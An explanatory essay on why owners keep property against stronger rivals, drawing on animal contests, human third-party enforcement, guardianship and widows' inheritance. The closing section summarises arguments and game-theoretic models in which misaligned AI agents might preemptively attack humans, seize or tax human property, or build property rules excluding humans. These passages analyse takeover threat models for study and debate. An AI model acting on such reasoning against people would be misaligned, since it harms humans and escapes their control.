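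The German Primate Center's *Guinea baboons share meat according to fixed social rules* (2025) describes how the quality of relationships and the structure of the society also affect which baboons get meat from which. So an animal that leaves a close companion's food alone may be responding to the companion rather than to possession. Even apes do not always show restraint. Unlike human children, captive apes given access to the same food as a partner did not respect the partner's claims.

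Almost all of this protection ends when the possessor lets go or moves away. Squirrels and scrub jays leave food in unguarded caches, but Brosnan points out that it may be safe only because other animals cannot find it. Some species move their caches when a competitor has been watching. Ravens go furthest towards enforcing possession, because uninvolved birds attack a raven that steals from another. This lets a raven keep what it holds when a larger or more dominant bird approaches, but the protection typically covers only what the raven possesses at the time.

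### Theft between species

Theft is common between species, where differences in strength are often much greater than within one. Biologists use the term kleptoparasitism for the theft of food that another animal has caught or collected. Lions drive cheetahs and African wild dogs from their kills. Bald eagles force ospreys to drop fish, and frigatebirds and skuas chase other seabirds until they give up their catch.

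The logic of the bourgeois strategy gives little reason to expect lions to respect a cheetah's ownership of a kill. Cheetahs almost never take carcasses from lions, so a lion that spared cheetahs would not make its own kills any safer. The lion also risks very little by taking the carcass, because the cheetah usually leaves rather than risk an injury that would stop it hunting. Even if lions respected possession among themselves, that would not protect cheetahs.

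The outcome changes with the balance of strength. Spotted hyenas can take a carcass from lionesses if enough hyenas gather, and may lose it when male lions arrive. Weaker animals mostly protect their food by means other than possession. Leopards haul carcasses into trees, and many smaller predators eat quickly or carry food to cover.

Some contests between species do involve ownership. Nakata and Goshima studied competition for shelters in Japan between a native crayfish and the introduced signal crayfish, considering which animal had arrived first and which was larger. Kokko and colleagues list the native species among those whose owners win only when the size difference is small. The same limit appears within *Agelenopsis* and a dozen other species.

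Strong species leave alone much of what weaker species hold, usually because they have no use for it, cannot reach it, or can feed more easily elsewhere. A real convention would require a stronger animal that wants the resource and could take it at little risk, but leaves it because the weaker one was there first. There is no well-known case of this between species that differ greatly in strength. This absence fits the models' predictions, but it is weak evidence because people notice a theft more readily than a predator passing up another animal's food.

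### Species in which the owner leaves

If some animals followed the anti-bourgeois strategy, possession would not protect even a strong owner. The best-known candidate for this strategy is *Oecobius civitas*, a social spider that lives on the undersides of rocks in Mexico. J. Wesley Burgess reported chains of displacement in this species, in which each resident leaves without attacking the newcomer.

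Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams tried to explain this with a model in which animals must find a site to breed, and sites outnumber animals. Owners are always somewhat more likely to win a fight. When few animals die while searching, a population of fighters evolves towards Bourgeois if the owner's advantage is large, and towards anti-Bourgeois if it is small. With a small advantage, fighting is not worth the risk of injury, because an owner that leaves has a good chance of finding an empty site.

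The reported behaviour could be stable under the model's conditions, but nobody has established that the spiders meet them. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams call their explanation a conjecture, because there is no evidence that owners in this species have only a small advantage. Measuring that advantage would require provoking fights between spiders that hide under rocks and rarely seem to fight. Researchers had also not seen the chain of displacements in any other colonial spider. A resident may run because something has disturbed it in the dark, without recognising the intruder as a rival.

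The other candidate is the goldeye, a North American fish that Fernet and Smith (1976) studied only in captivity, in staged encounters. A fish in a tank cannot leave the area or look for another territory, so its behaviour there may not show what it would do in the wild. These two doubtful cases are weak evidence that any species follows the anti-bourgeois strategy.

### How large a gap ownership can offset

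An experimenter could test whether animals respect a weaker owner by letting two animals compete for a resource neither owns, giving it to the loser, and seeing whether the winner takes it. Contests between male jumping spiders come close to this test, since size matters until one male has a female to defend. Ownership then offsets a disadvantage in size, but it does so because the owner resists, and the intruder still takes the owner's strength into account.

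When the challenger can see that it is stronger, ownership alone has made up for only modest differences in strength, and in many species an owner that is clearly smaller loses. Some owners at a greater disadvantage have kept their property, but something else protected it. The moulted mantis shrimp could hide its weakness, the macaque could run or call for help, and the female baboon could make herself hard for a rival to keep. A cheetah has none of these protections against a lion and loses its kill.

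## How do human communities protect owners who cannot defend themselves?

Human communities protect owners who cannot defend themselves largely through third-party enforcement, in which someone other than the owner punishes a taker. Such enforcement is largely why a five-year-old can inherit a house and a bedridden man of ninety can keep his savings, although almost any healthy adult could overpower either of them. Few if any other animals protect the property of such weak owners. Ravens that attack a thief come closest, but they mostly protect food that the owner still holds, whereas people also respect the property of owners who are asleep, in hospital or abroad.

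### How much punishment is enough

An owner who cannot resist is safe only if the punishment a taker can expect outweighs V, the value of the thing. If q is the probability that other people punish the taker and P is the loss they impose, respect for a helpless owner is stable when

qP > V.

With V at 10 and P at 50, q must exceed 0.2, however weak the owner is.

The condition is slightly easier to meet if the punishers also make the taker return what was taken. Taking is then worth (1 − q)V − qP, so q only has to exceed V/(V + P), which is one-sixth in this example. A community that punishes one theft in six therefore protects a helpless owner about as well as owners can protect themselves if they win one fight in six and inflict a loss of 50 on a defeated intruder.

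A community can easily fall short of these figures because punishing a thief takes several steps. If neighbours notice 60% of thefts, identify the thief in half of those cases and punish half of the thieves they identify, q is only 0.15. The owner's weakness can also lower q, since a small child or a person with dementia may not notice a loss or be able to report it. More valuable property also needs heavier punishment. If a field is worth 100 to the taker and the village never imposes a punishment above 50, even certain punishment will not protect it.

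### Property as a convention

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that people could come to respect property without a ruler to make them, because each person sees an advantage in leaving other people's goods alone as long as others do the same. He compared them to two men rowing a boat, who fall into a common stroke without any promise because neither can move the boat alone.

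The British economist Robert Sugden connected Hume's account to the hawk-dove game in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986) and *Spontaneous Order* (1989). *Possession is nine tenths of the law* explains that he replaced reproductive success with utility and natural selection with learning. People try different behaviours, keep those that serve them well, and can settle on the rule "defend what you possess, give way to other possessors", much as animals can evolve to follow it.

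Sugden's best-known example comes from a fishing village in Yorkshire. After a storm, the first person on a stretch of shore could gather driftwood into piles above the tide line and mark each pile with two stones. Other villagers left the wood alone, even when nobody was guarding it, but they could take it if it was still there after two more high tides.

He also offered an explanation of why owners win rather than intruders. People who want to avoid a fight look for a difference they expect both sides to notice, and possession is easy to see. Once they have used possession to settle one kind of dispute, they extend it to others by analogy. Hume had likewise thought that imagination plays a large part in which rules of property people adopt.

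The bourgeois strategy alone does not protect an owner who cannot fight, but Sugden argued that a convention acquires moral force. People who live by it resent anyone who harms them by breaking it. They also disapprove of breaches against others, because they are better off if the people they deal with follow the rule. They can therefore disapprove of a thief even when the victim cannot fight back.

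### Why would anyone punish?

Villagers lose nothing by disapproving of a thief, but confronting him may take time, end a friendship or lead to injury. Suppose one villager loses 2 by punishing a thief, which prevents later thefts that would have taken a total of 50 from 100 villagers, in equal shares. The village gains 48 overall, but the punisher loses 1.5 because his share of the benefit is only 0.5, so every villager would prefer someone else to do it.

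Hume argued that people share an interest in the general rule of respecting property, though not in each application of it. Returning a fortune to a miser may do no good on its own, he wrote, but everyone benefits from the whole scheme. The same reasoning applies to helpless owners, because if a village allowed people to take from them, its members would have to argue over who counts as helpless, and any strong owner could become helpless through illness. Everyone therefore has a reason to want the rule, but that alone doesn't give anyone a reason to take on the work of enforcing it.

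People have a more personal interest in protecting weak owners because they may be weak themselves one day. Every adult was once a child and most expect to grow old. The rule that favours older animals is similar, in that one change of role in a lifetime can be enough to sustain it. Parents also cannot defend property after they die, so they can be sure of leaving it to young children only if a rule protects orphans.

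In *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, the legal scholar Kenton Yee shows that respect for possession between equals is stable if each person has any chance of being an owner. If there were one plot of land for every four people, a person would be the owner in only a fifth of encounters, but the rule would still hold because owners would fight. A helpless owner can't fight, so even a thief who expects to be old one day gains by robbing him, unless people later treat the thief according to what he did.

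Communities could make punishment reliable by also punishing those who fail to punish. The American political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in 1986 that a norm cannot survive without a second norm that enforces it. Yee points out that this leads to a regress, because the second norm needs a third, and so on. He adds that evolutionarily stable strategies avoid the problem. In his model they avoid it because owners do the enforcing themselves, so the regress returns when owners cannot.

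One solution is a punishment that requires no sacrifice from the punisher. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, modelled people who help each other in need but refuse to help anyone who has not contributed to a common project. Refusing spares them the effort of helping, so nobody has to be rewarded for doing it. If a village treated defending a helpless neighbour as such a project, a man who did nothing during a theft could find that nobody helped with his own harvest.

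But these sanctions will support other rules equally well. Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. If people punish both rule-breakers and those who fail to punish them, almost any rule can be stable, including one that lets a man's brothers strip his widow of her land. If a neighbour took her side, others would then refuse to help him with his harvest. Punishing bystanders can therefore explain why protection lasts, but not which owners receive it.

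### Law as a public signal

People who are willing to punish may still hold back because they do not know whether others will join them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled this problem in *What Is Law?* (2012). A seller deals with two buyers and may cheat either one. The buyers can respond only by refusing to trade with him for a while, and it takes both to deter him. Suppose cheating gains him 10 and each boycott costs him 6. If only one buyer boycotts him, she gives up her own trade and he still comes out 4 ahead, whereas he loses 2 if both do.

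Each buyer has her own idea of what counts as cheating, so neither can be sure the other will judge a case as she does. Hadfield and Weingast add an institution that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. It has no police, but it works because each buyer knows that the other has heard the same ruling, and each is willing to boycott if she expects the other to join her. On this account, law can come before the state, and it works better when its rules are public, clear, stable and general.

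Experiments offer some support for the idea that an announcement can coordinate people even if nobody enforces it. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* describes hawk-dove games run by Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler, in which a third person recommended one of the two peaceful outcomes but could not enforce it. Players moved towards the recommended outcome. However, they were settling their own contest, so the games did not test whether people would give something up to protect somebody else.

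A public ruling raises q in the inequality by turning scattered disapproval into joint action. It can also raise P, since ten neighbours who stop trading with a thief impose a larger loss than one. But a helpless owner adds nothing to a boycott. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers will follow the institution only if its rulings fit their own sense of wrong closely enough, so it has to satisfy the people whose cooperation it needs, and she is not one of them. She still benefits if the rule is general, because "Nobody may take another person's field" covers her even if the people who uphold it are thinking only of their own fields.

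### Experiments on human ownership

Marco Fabbri, Matteo Rizzolli and Antonello Maruotti tested whether adults would adopt the bourgeois strategy without any law to guide them. In their experiment, reported in *Possession is nine tenths of the law*, 474 people played 30 rounds of the hawk-dove game for money in groups of six, with a randomly chosen partner each round. The prize was 50 tokens, losing a fight cost 100, and sharing the prize cost each player 10. The instructions did not mention property or possession. In equilibrium, players who ignored all differences between themselves would have chosen Hawk seven times in twelve.

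What varied was the difference between the two players in each pair:

- in one version, the computer gave the tokens to one of them at random;
- in two others, they competed for the tokens in a treasure hunt or a tedious task with on-screen sliders;
- in the remaining two, nobody held the tokens beforehand, and the players received only a colour, either at random or according to who won a treasure hunt.

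Possession always led players towards the bourgeois convention rather than its reverse. Players defended most often when they had earned the tokens through the slider task. A randomly assigned colour produced no clear convention, although in theory it should work as well as possession. A colour that players had earned did produce one. Intruders attacked at similarly low rates in every version except the one with random colours. The participants may have brought their habits about property into the laboratory.

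Human respect for ownership also depends on how damaging fights are. In *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* (DeScioli and Wilson, 2011), people moved avatars through a virtual landscape, where they could gather food worth real money and fight over it. The avatar that arrived first was more likely to win when the food lay in patches, but not when it was spread evenly. Damaging fights were rare when the food was spread evenly.

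Fabbri and his colleagues gave every player the same chance of winning a fight, so intruders always risked losing. Other researchers have removed that risk with games in which one person may take money from another who cannot respond. According to *Possession is nine tenths of the law*, people in many such experiments still respect the other person's money to some extent. These results are some of the most direct evidence that people can spare a helpless owner, but the sums are usually small, and the participants know that researchers will see their choices.

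Some people will also pay to punish on behalf of a person who cannot react. In *Third-party punishment and social norms* by Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2004), an observer watched one player divide money with a passive recipient and could then spend his own money to reduce the divider's. About 60% of observers punished dividers who gave away less than half. But the average punishment was smaller than the gain from keeping everything (qP was below V), so selfishness was still profitable.

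### Children as owners and enforcers

By age three, children object to some thefts that do not affect them. In *Young children's understanding of violations of property rights* (Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011), two- and three-year-olds watched a person take an object and try to throw it away. The object belonged to that person, to the child or to a third party. Both age groups often protested when the object was their own, but only the three-year-olds protested more when it belonged to a third party than when it belonged to the person throwing it away.

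Three-year-olds will protest on behalf of an owner who has left the room. In an experiment by Vaish, Missana and Tomasello (2011), a child and two puppets each made a picture or a clay sculpture. One puppet then left, and the other destroyed the absent puppet's work. Children protested more than when the puppet did something similar but harmless. When the absent puppet came back, they were also more likely to tell it what had happened and to treat it kindly. In the inequality, telling the owner raises q even if the child never punishes anyone.

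Psychologists disagree about how much such protests reveal. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) examine experiments in which children object when someone breaks a rule, and argue that the reaction has more than one possible explanation. A child may, for instance, be reacting to disobedience towards an adult, without any idea of what people are entitled to. This may not matter much for the protection of weak owners, since a protest can deter a taker whatever the child's reason for it. It would matter if children stopped protesting whenever the adult approved of the taking.

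*Children, but not great apes, respect ownership* (Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues, 2020) came closer to testing a defenceless owner. Two individuals sat on opposite sides of an apparatus, and each pushed two pieces of food along clear tubes onto trays that both could reach. Colours showed who had worked for which piece. In half of the test sessions, a barrier then kept one individual from the trays for 45 seconds while the other could take all the food.

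Chimpanzees who had this head start took all four pieces in 95% of trials, and bonobos did so in 85%. The apes sat in separate rooms, so a robbed partner could not retaliate. Overall, the apes were about as likely to take their partner's food as their own. Four-year-old German children took everything in 4% of trials, and about 94% of what they collected was their own. They took something of their partner's in 32 of 224 trials, but handed it back in 18 of those 32. In both conditions, about 60% of the children's relevant remarks were about ownership ("that one isn't yours"), and almost none were about fairness.

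The researchers also recorded which member of each pair was dominant, to check whether weaker owners lost more. The owner's dominance had no significant effect in either the apes or the children. With only 14 pairs of each, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. A dominant four-year-old is also not much stronger than his playmate. The children could see each other, and the experimenter had turned her back but was still in the room, so they may have expected to get in trouble if they took too much.

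Children's behaviour when the owner is away suggests that being watched does matter. In *Children's respect for ownership across diverse societies*, Kanngiesser, Rossano and colleagues (2019) ran a similar task with 152 children aged five to seven in four societies. Most took only their own things while their partner was there. With the partner gone, some children in every society still respected the partner's property, but the proportion varied considerably between societies. If restraint towards a helpless owner were simply part of human nature, it should not vary so much.

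*Not by Strength Alone* (Pietraszewski and Shaw, 2015) did vary the owner's strength, though only in stories told to children aged six to eight. Each story described two people in conflict over a resource, and the children predicted who would win. The stories varied who owned the resource, who was hungrier, who was bigger or stronger, and who had stronger allies. The children's answers followed the logic of contests of endurance even when several of these cues conflicted. Children of this age therefore seem to treat ownership as one advantage among several, which strength or hunger can offset.

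The children were predicting who would win, not judging who should, so a child could expect a bully to keep a stolen toy and still tell the teacher. Pietraszewski and Shaw suggest that, among adults, natural selection would favour people who appeal to ownership against stronger opponents and rely on strength against weaker ones. This is close to the discriminating strategy that spares only dangerous owners. They infer that owners must sometimes show that they can defend their claims.

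### When owners give way to need

Human owners sometimes let hungry people take part of what they hold. The British anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones proposed in *A selfish origin for human food sharing* (1984) that much of the sharing among hunters is "tolerated theft". A hunter who brings home a large animal can use only so much meat, while a hungry neighbour badly wants his first piece. The neighbour would fight harder for that piece than the hunter, so the hunter lets him take it.

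Suppose a hunter has four portions of meat and an equally strong neighbour has none. To each of them, a first portion is worth 10, a second 6, a third 3 and a fourth 1. The hunter gives up his fourth portion because it is worth 1 to him and 10 to the neighbour. He also gives up his third, which is worth 3 to him and 6 to the neighbour. He keeps his second because it is worth 6 to him and would be worth only 3 to the neighbour, so each ends up with two.

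Tolerated theft can happen even when the owner isn't weak, but a weak owner loses more. If the hunter loses three times as much as the neighbour per minute of a dispute, each of his portions counts for only a third as much in deciding who persists longer. His second portion then has a weight of 2 against the neighbour's 3, so he has to surrender it as well. He keeps the last one, which has a weight of about 3.3 against 1. Need therefore helps a weak owner keep what he needs most, but an owner who can offer no resistance keeps nothing.

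If tolerated theft explained all sharing, those who cannot fight should get the least, yet foraging communities often feed old people and orphans who could never press a claim. Other anthropologists think hunters share because they expect something back later or because generosity improves their reputation, and both explanations more easily account for sharing with helpless members of the group. Where tolerated theft does operate, third parties do not treat the taking as a wrong, so q is close to zero for surplus food even in communities that would punish the theft of a bow.

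### Orphans and their guardians

An orphan's property is in danger mainly from the adult who manages it. Roman law dealt with this by making guardians answerable to people other than the child. A guardian often had to give security before managing the estate, and he had to present accounts when the guardianship ended. Other people could also act if the child did not notice a theft or could not complain. According to Justinian's *Institutes*, the sixth-century textbook of Roman law, anyone could accuse a guardian of dishonesty, including a mother, grandmother or nurse, although women could not normally bring such charges.

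A guardian who embezzled had to pay double what he took. The fine alone was a weak deterrent, because someone who takes 10 and pays 20 if caught gains on average if he is caught less than half the time. The security made it easier to recover the money. A guardian removed for dishonesty also suffered legal disgrace, which raised the total penalty, P, above the fine.

Such laws did not always work. The orator Demosthenes was seven when his father died in Athens in the 370s BC, leaving an estate that Demosthenes later put at nearly 14 talents. By his account, his three guardians handed over property worth little more than one talent when he came of age. Athenian law gave a senior magistrate charge of orphans and allowed any citizen to prosecute on their behalf, but nobody stopped the guardians while he was a minor. Demosthenes sued one of them himself at about 20 and won 10 talents, but he had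 trouble collecting much of it.

His case suggests that orphans have an advantage over other helpless owners because they grow up. A guardian who steals from a boy of seven knows he will later have to deal with a man of 20. Somebody with advancing dementia poses no such threat, so guardianship for the very old has to depend more on relatives, courts and heirs, and the heirs may want the property for themselves.

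A third party strong enough to deter everyone else from robbing an owner is also strong enough to rob that owner, unless someone can punish it. In London, the mayor and aldermen supervised the estates that citizens left to their young children, and the City held much of the money. The children's relatives could not boycott or outvote the City, and during the seventeenth century it spent the funds on its own needs until it could no longer repay them. In 1694 Parliament had to pass an act to settle the debt.

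### Widows and their land

Widows can usually defend themselves better than orphans because they are adults who can speak for themselves and work their own land. In parts of Africa, however, a dead man's relatives often take the house, cattle or fields. Amber Peterman (2012), in *Widowhood and Asset Inheritance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, used national household surveys from 15 countries and found that on average fewer than half of widows reported inheriting any of their husband's assets. Wealthier and better educated widows were more likely to have inherited something.

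The best figures on land come from Zambia, where researchers interviewed the same 5,342 rural households in 2001 and 2004. Antony Chapoto, Thomas Jayne and Nicole Mason (2011) analysed the interviews in *Widows' Land Security in the Era of HIV/AIDS*. Among households whose male head had died between the two surveys, roughly a third controlled less than half as much land as before, but more than a quarter controlled at least as much.

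Older widows kept their land more securely than younger ones, the opposite of what we would expect if physical weakness explained these losses. Widows related to the local headman also kept their land more securely. An older woman is more likely to have adult sons and decades of good relations with her neighbours, and a headman's relative has influence with the person who settles disputes. q is therefore likely to be higher for both, even though neither is better able to resist a group of brothers-in-law.

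In the Zambian data, widows from relatively wealthy households lost a larger share of their land than those from poor ones. This need not conflict with Peterman's finding about wealth, because Peterman looked at whether a widow inherited anything at all, while Chapoto and his colleagues looked at how much land the household kept. Wealth may help a woman secure something for herself while also making the rest of the estate more attractive to her in-laws, since it raises V.

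Many relatives who take a widow's land do not think of it as theft. Under customary rules, a field may belong to the husband's family, with the wife entitled to use it only through him. The relatives who would normally punish a theft inside the family are then the ones taking the land, and neighbours who accept the custom see nothing to punish. Zambia's Intestate Succession Act of 1989 reserves a fifth of a man's estate for his widow and half for his children when he leaves no will, but it excludes land held under customary law. For most village fields, the Act therefore gives neighbours no public signal that would help them act together on the widow's behalf.

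If the prospect of weakness motivates people to support rules that protect weak owners, husbands' interest in their wives' future should add some support for letting widows inherit land. Brian Dillon and Alessandra Voena (2018), in *Widows' land rights and agricultural investment*, found that married couples in Zambia invested less in their land in villages where widows do not inherit it. The couples evidently foresaw that the wife might lose the land. They could reduce their investment on their own, but changing the custom would require the rest of the village to agree.

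The comparison with orphans suggests that communities do not withhold protection in proportion to an owner's weakness. A Roman child of three had far less power than a Zambian widow of 30, but the law recognised the child as the owner and allowed others to act for him. The comparison is imperfect because it sets a legal code against survey data, and the code does not show how many Roman orphans were robbed. The contrast between older and younger widows is better evidence because it comes from the same villages and years.

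### Owners outside the community

Groups that the stronger side regards as outsiders have the hardest time getting allies and standing. *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation* proposes that human intuitions about ownership come from two mental systems, one for competition over resources and another for mutually beneficial cooperation. If so, the strong may use only the competitive system when dealing with people they do not expect to cooperate with. One example is colonial governments that enforced property law among settlers while seizing indigenous peoples' land.

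In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat them gently, but that people "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them", and that such creatures could not own anything. Hume thought animals were in this position, and he wrote that Europeans' superior power had tempted them to see Native Americans in the same way.

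An orphan in Hume's own society was as unable as Hume's imagined creatures to make anyone feel his resentment, yet he could own an estate because other members of society would resent a theft on his behalf. The creatures have no such strong allies, but Hume saw that the weak could gain them. He wrote that men in many countries had enough combined force to deny women all property, but that women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance and so gain a share in the rights of society. In his account, women could do this without matching men in strength because some men had their own reasons to side with them.

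## Would AI agents need property rules that also protect humans?

AI agents are programs that pursue goals over many steps without a person directing each one. If they became strong enough to take human property at little risk, humans would be in much the same position as Hume's imagined creatures. Some writers nevertheless expect such agents to leave much of that property alone out of self-interest. They differ over whether humans would be protected by their remaining power to fight, by doing work that AIs still want done, or by having a place in a property system that AIs also rely on. None of these arguments requires AIs to care about people, so they should hold even for misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with what humans want.

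### Humans who can still fight

In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AIs of roughly human ability, which could do humans serious harm but might lose an all-out conflict. Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI's goals differ from the company's, the company gains by replacing it, and governments would help the company if the AI resisted. An AI that foresees this has reason to disable humans first, so humans who expect such an attack have reason to act before the AI does.

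In the model, each side either ignores the other or attacks, which means trying to disable the other permanently. The table shows the payoff to the side named on the left, whether humans or AIs.

| | against Attack | against Ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | 0 | 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. The model treats humans as one player and AIs as the other. It assumes that attacking is better than having to defend, that a successful attacker gains the resources the loser would have used, and that fighting destroys some of those resources, most of all when both sides attack.

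Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted, on its own, works only for some payoffs. It can lead to an arrangement in which humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey, with payoffs of 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for AIs. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement fails, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient and would be left with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring them.

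They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Without courts, trade is a prisoner's dilemma too. In their example, a buyer gets 5 by taking the goods without paying and 3 by paying, so nobody trades and each side gets 1. If a court makes the defaulter compensate the other side, defaulting yields only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

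No court could enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the side that broke it might destroy everyone who could sue. Courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for a new vaccine. Each exchange benefits both sides, and a side that attacks loses all future exchanges. Suppose, for illustration, that peace without trade is worth 3,000 to each side and that trade adds 300 a year. After seven years, peace with trade has yielded each side 5,100, more than it would get from a one-sided attack.

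If trade changes only the payoff from peace, mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by holding back. Trade therefore gives two sides a reason to stay at peace only if they already have some trust in each other.

The model does not cover an owner with no chance of winning a fight. Salib and Goldstein set aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, and accept that these might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. They expect AIs in the short and medium term to usually be less powerful than that. They also think trade could continue even if AIs became that powerful, because they might still have a use for human work.

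### Humans who can withhold their work

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks how an AI far stronger than humanity would treat people who make something it wants. His example is an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by letting it pass, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then assumes that humans cannot punish the AI and asks what else could restrain it.

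If several AIs control different areas, people who lose too much to one can move to another, so each AI may do better to take only part of what people produce. If a single AI controls every area, people cannot leave, but those who lose everything have less reason to produce more. The AI may therefore tax them moderately to preserve its future revenue.

Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T the yearly tax. Let δ be how much the AI values a gain next year relative to the same gain now. Taxing is at least as good as seizing if

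δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose the AI could either seize 100 now and 20 in each later year, or collect 40 in tax every year. It will tax if its discount factor, δ, is at least 0.75.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything from humans. Humans respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, so the AI can get a large supply of zinc only by paying in advance. If buying is worth 10 to the AI and doing something else is worth 8, the AI will pay if it values a later delivery at 80% or more of an immediate one. Humans then deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise seize what little they have. A less patient AI ignores the humans, who remain at subsistence.

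These models explain why an AI might keep people alive and productive, but people keep all their property only under trade. A tax takes some of it every year without compensation, and in the bleakest case humans avoid theft because they have little to steal. Withholding work protects future output but not land, minerals or savings that already exist.

Even this protection depends on humans producing something that AIs want. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage here, as do Salib and Goldstein. An AI that is better than humans at everything could still gain by leaving simple work to them and spending its time where its lead is greatest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the premise that humans would have something to offer in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect superhuman AIs to think so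 fast that humans would seem little more than statues, with no abilities worth trading for.

Comparative advantage explains why trading with humans can be better than ignoring them, but not why trade would be better than taking the land and energy they use. Suppose the AI in the example above could seize the zinc mines and extract 50 a year with its own machines. That is more than the tax of 40, so it would seize them no matter how much it valued the future. Thompson's model rules this out by assuming that a seizure reduces later income below what a tax would raise.

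He also expects AIs to be patient, because they have no natural lifespan. But patience also depends on investment returns. An AI that could double its resources every year by investing them would value a unit of zinc next year at only half a unit now. Its δ would be 0.5, so it would seize everything at once.

### Humans who own property but do not work

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi proposes that AIs should be able to earn wages and own things. (Assadi works at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories.) AIs would then depend on the same property system as humans, and taking from humans would damage it. This gives AIs a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on whether seizing property takes more resources than buying it. The argument would hold even if human labour were worthless, in which case humans could live off land and shares.

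Assadi compares humans with Alaskans, whose state contains about $1 trillion of property, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could win a war against them. He thinks they refrain mainly because taking Alaskans' property would destroy trust in property everywhere, since every owner would fear being next. People who expected to lose what they earned would work and invest less, which would leave less for anyone to buy.

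Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918–21 under which the state nationalised industry and requisitioned farm produce. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he told Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But the Bolsheviks took from the people who did the work, and did so during a civil war. Filan objected that AIs would be taking from people who by then produced nothing. Output would fall only if working AIs also came to expect their own property to be stolen.

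Assadi calls secure property a focal point, an arrangement that everyone follows because everyone expects the others to. Like the bourgeois strategy, it doesn't depend on goodwill. He considers three other arrangements that AIs could settle on: property for a single superintelligence, property for AIs with a superhuman ability to coordinate, and property for AIs alone. His argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to one of these.

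### One AI or many

A single AI that could do everything for itself would not need a property system. Assadi accepts this but expects AIs to gain power gradually. They already outdo humans at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so he thinks they will spend a long time working within human institutions. A sudden leap would require AIs to improve themselves rapidly using the chips they already had and data they generated themselves. He puts the chance of that at 5–10%. He told Filan that the risk of human extinction or enslavement is around 5–10% even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

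Yudkowsky and Soares write in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement that whether one AI will dominate is a "hard call". One might turn an early breakthrough into control of the world, or several might merge or build a joint successor to pursue all their goals. The number of separate interests matters more here than the number of machines. Salib and Goldstein think the first AI of general human ability could amount to a single actor even if it ran as millions of copies, because copies with identical goals might act together. If one actor does dominate, humans can no longer rely on AIs' need for shared rules and would instead depend on that actor finding them worth taxing or trading with.

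### Where would AIs draw the line?

Even if many separate AIs need property rules, those rules could cover AIs alone. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human property law, which never protected the dodo. They argue that two AIs can agree to leave each other's things alone without agreeing that humans own most of the Earth. An AI that robbed humans wouldn't look untrustworthy to other AIs, just as a man who takes eggs from his hen doesn't look like a thief to other people.

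Assadi answered that people do not trade with animals such as ants because ants, unlike humans, cannot understand an offer. He pointed out that Amazon does not interfere with a man selling ice cream on the beach, although its methods of organising people and property are far more sophisticated than his. Filan suggested that AIs might develop forms of cooperation that humans could not understand at all. Assadi replied that humans would still belong to the parts of the system they understood, provided that humans and AIs had started in the same system.

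The ice cream seller is a weak example of an owner who cannot fight back, because Amazon leaves him alone in a society where courts and police already recognize and protect his ownership. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer the opposite case of a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They predict that humans would end up with almost all the power regardless of the laws. If they are right that property goes to whoever has power, legal title will protect humans only while someone is able and willing to enforce it.

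AIs might also have better ways to judge one another than watching how each treats humans. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could inspect each other's minds, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. Assadi doubts that either method would remove the need for trust. He argues that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a flaw in a jointly built AI. If he is right, AIs would still have to predict each other's behaviour from past conduct. But an AI's conduct towards humans predicts its conduct towards other AIs only if it treats the two alike.

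One of Assadi's examples suggests that a theft mainly alarms owners who can see themselves in the victim's place. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States broke its agreements with the Cherokee and took their land. Assadi considers this a mistake even in selfish terms, because it gave other Native American nations good reason to distrust American promises. White settlers, however, had little reason to fear for their own farms.

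Assadi also accepts that the strong may gain by taking part of what the weak own. Thomas Jefferson had earlier pressed the Cherokee to adopt modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and to give up the rest. Assadi told Filan that this policy was economically rational, though he did not claim it was just. AI agents that care about the property system might therefore not seize everything humans own, but still leave them with much less than they own now.

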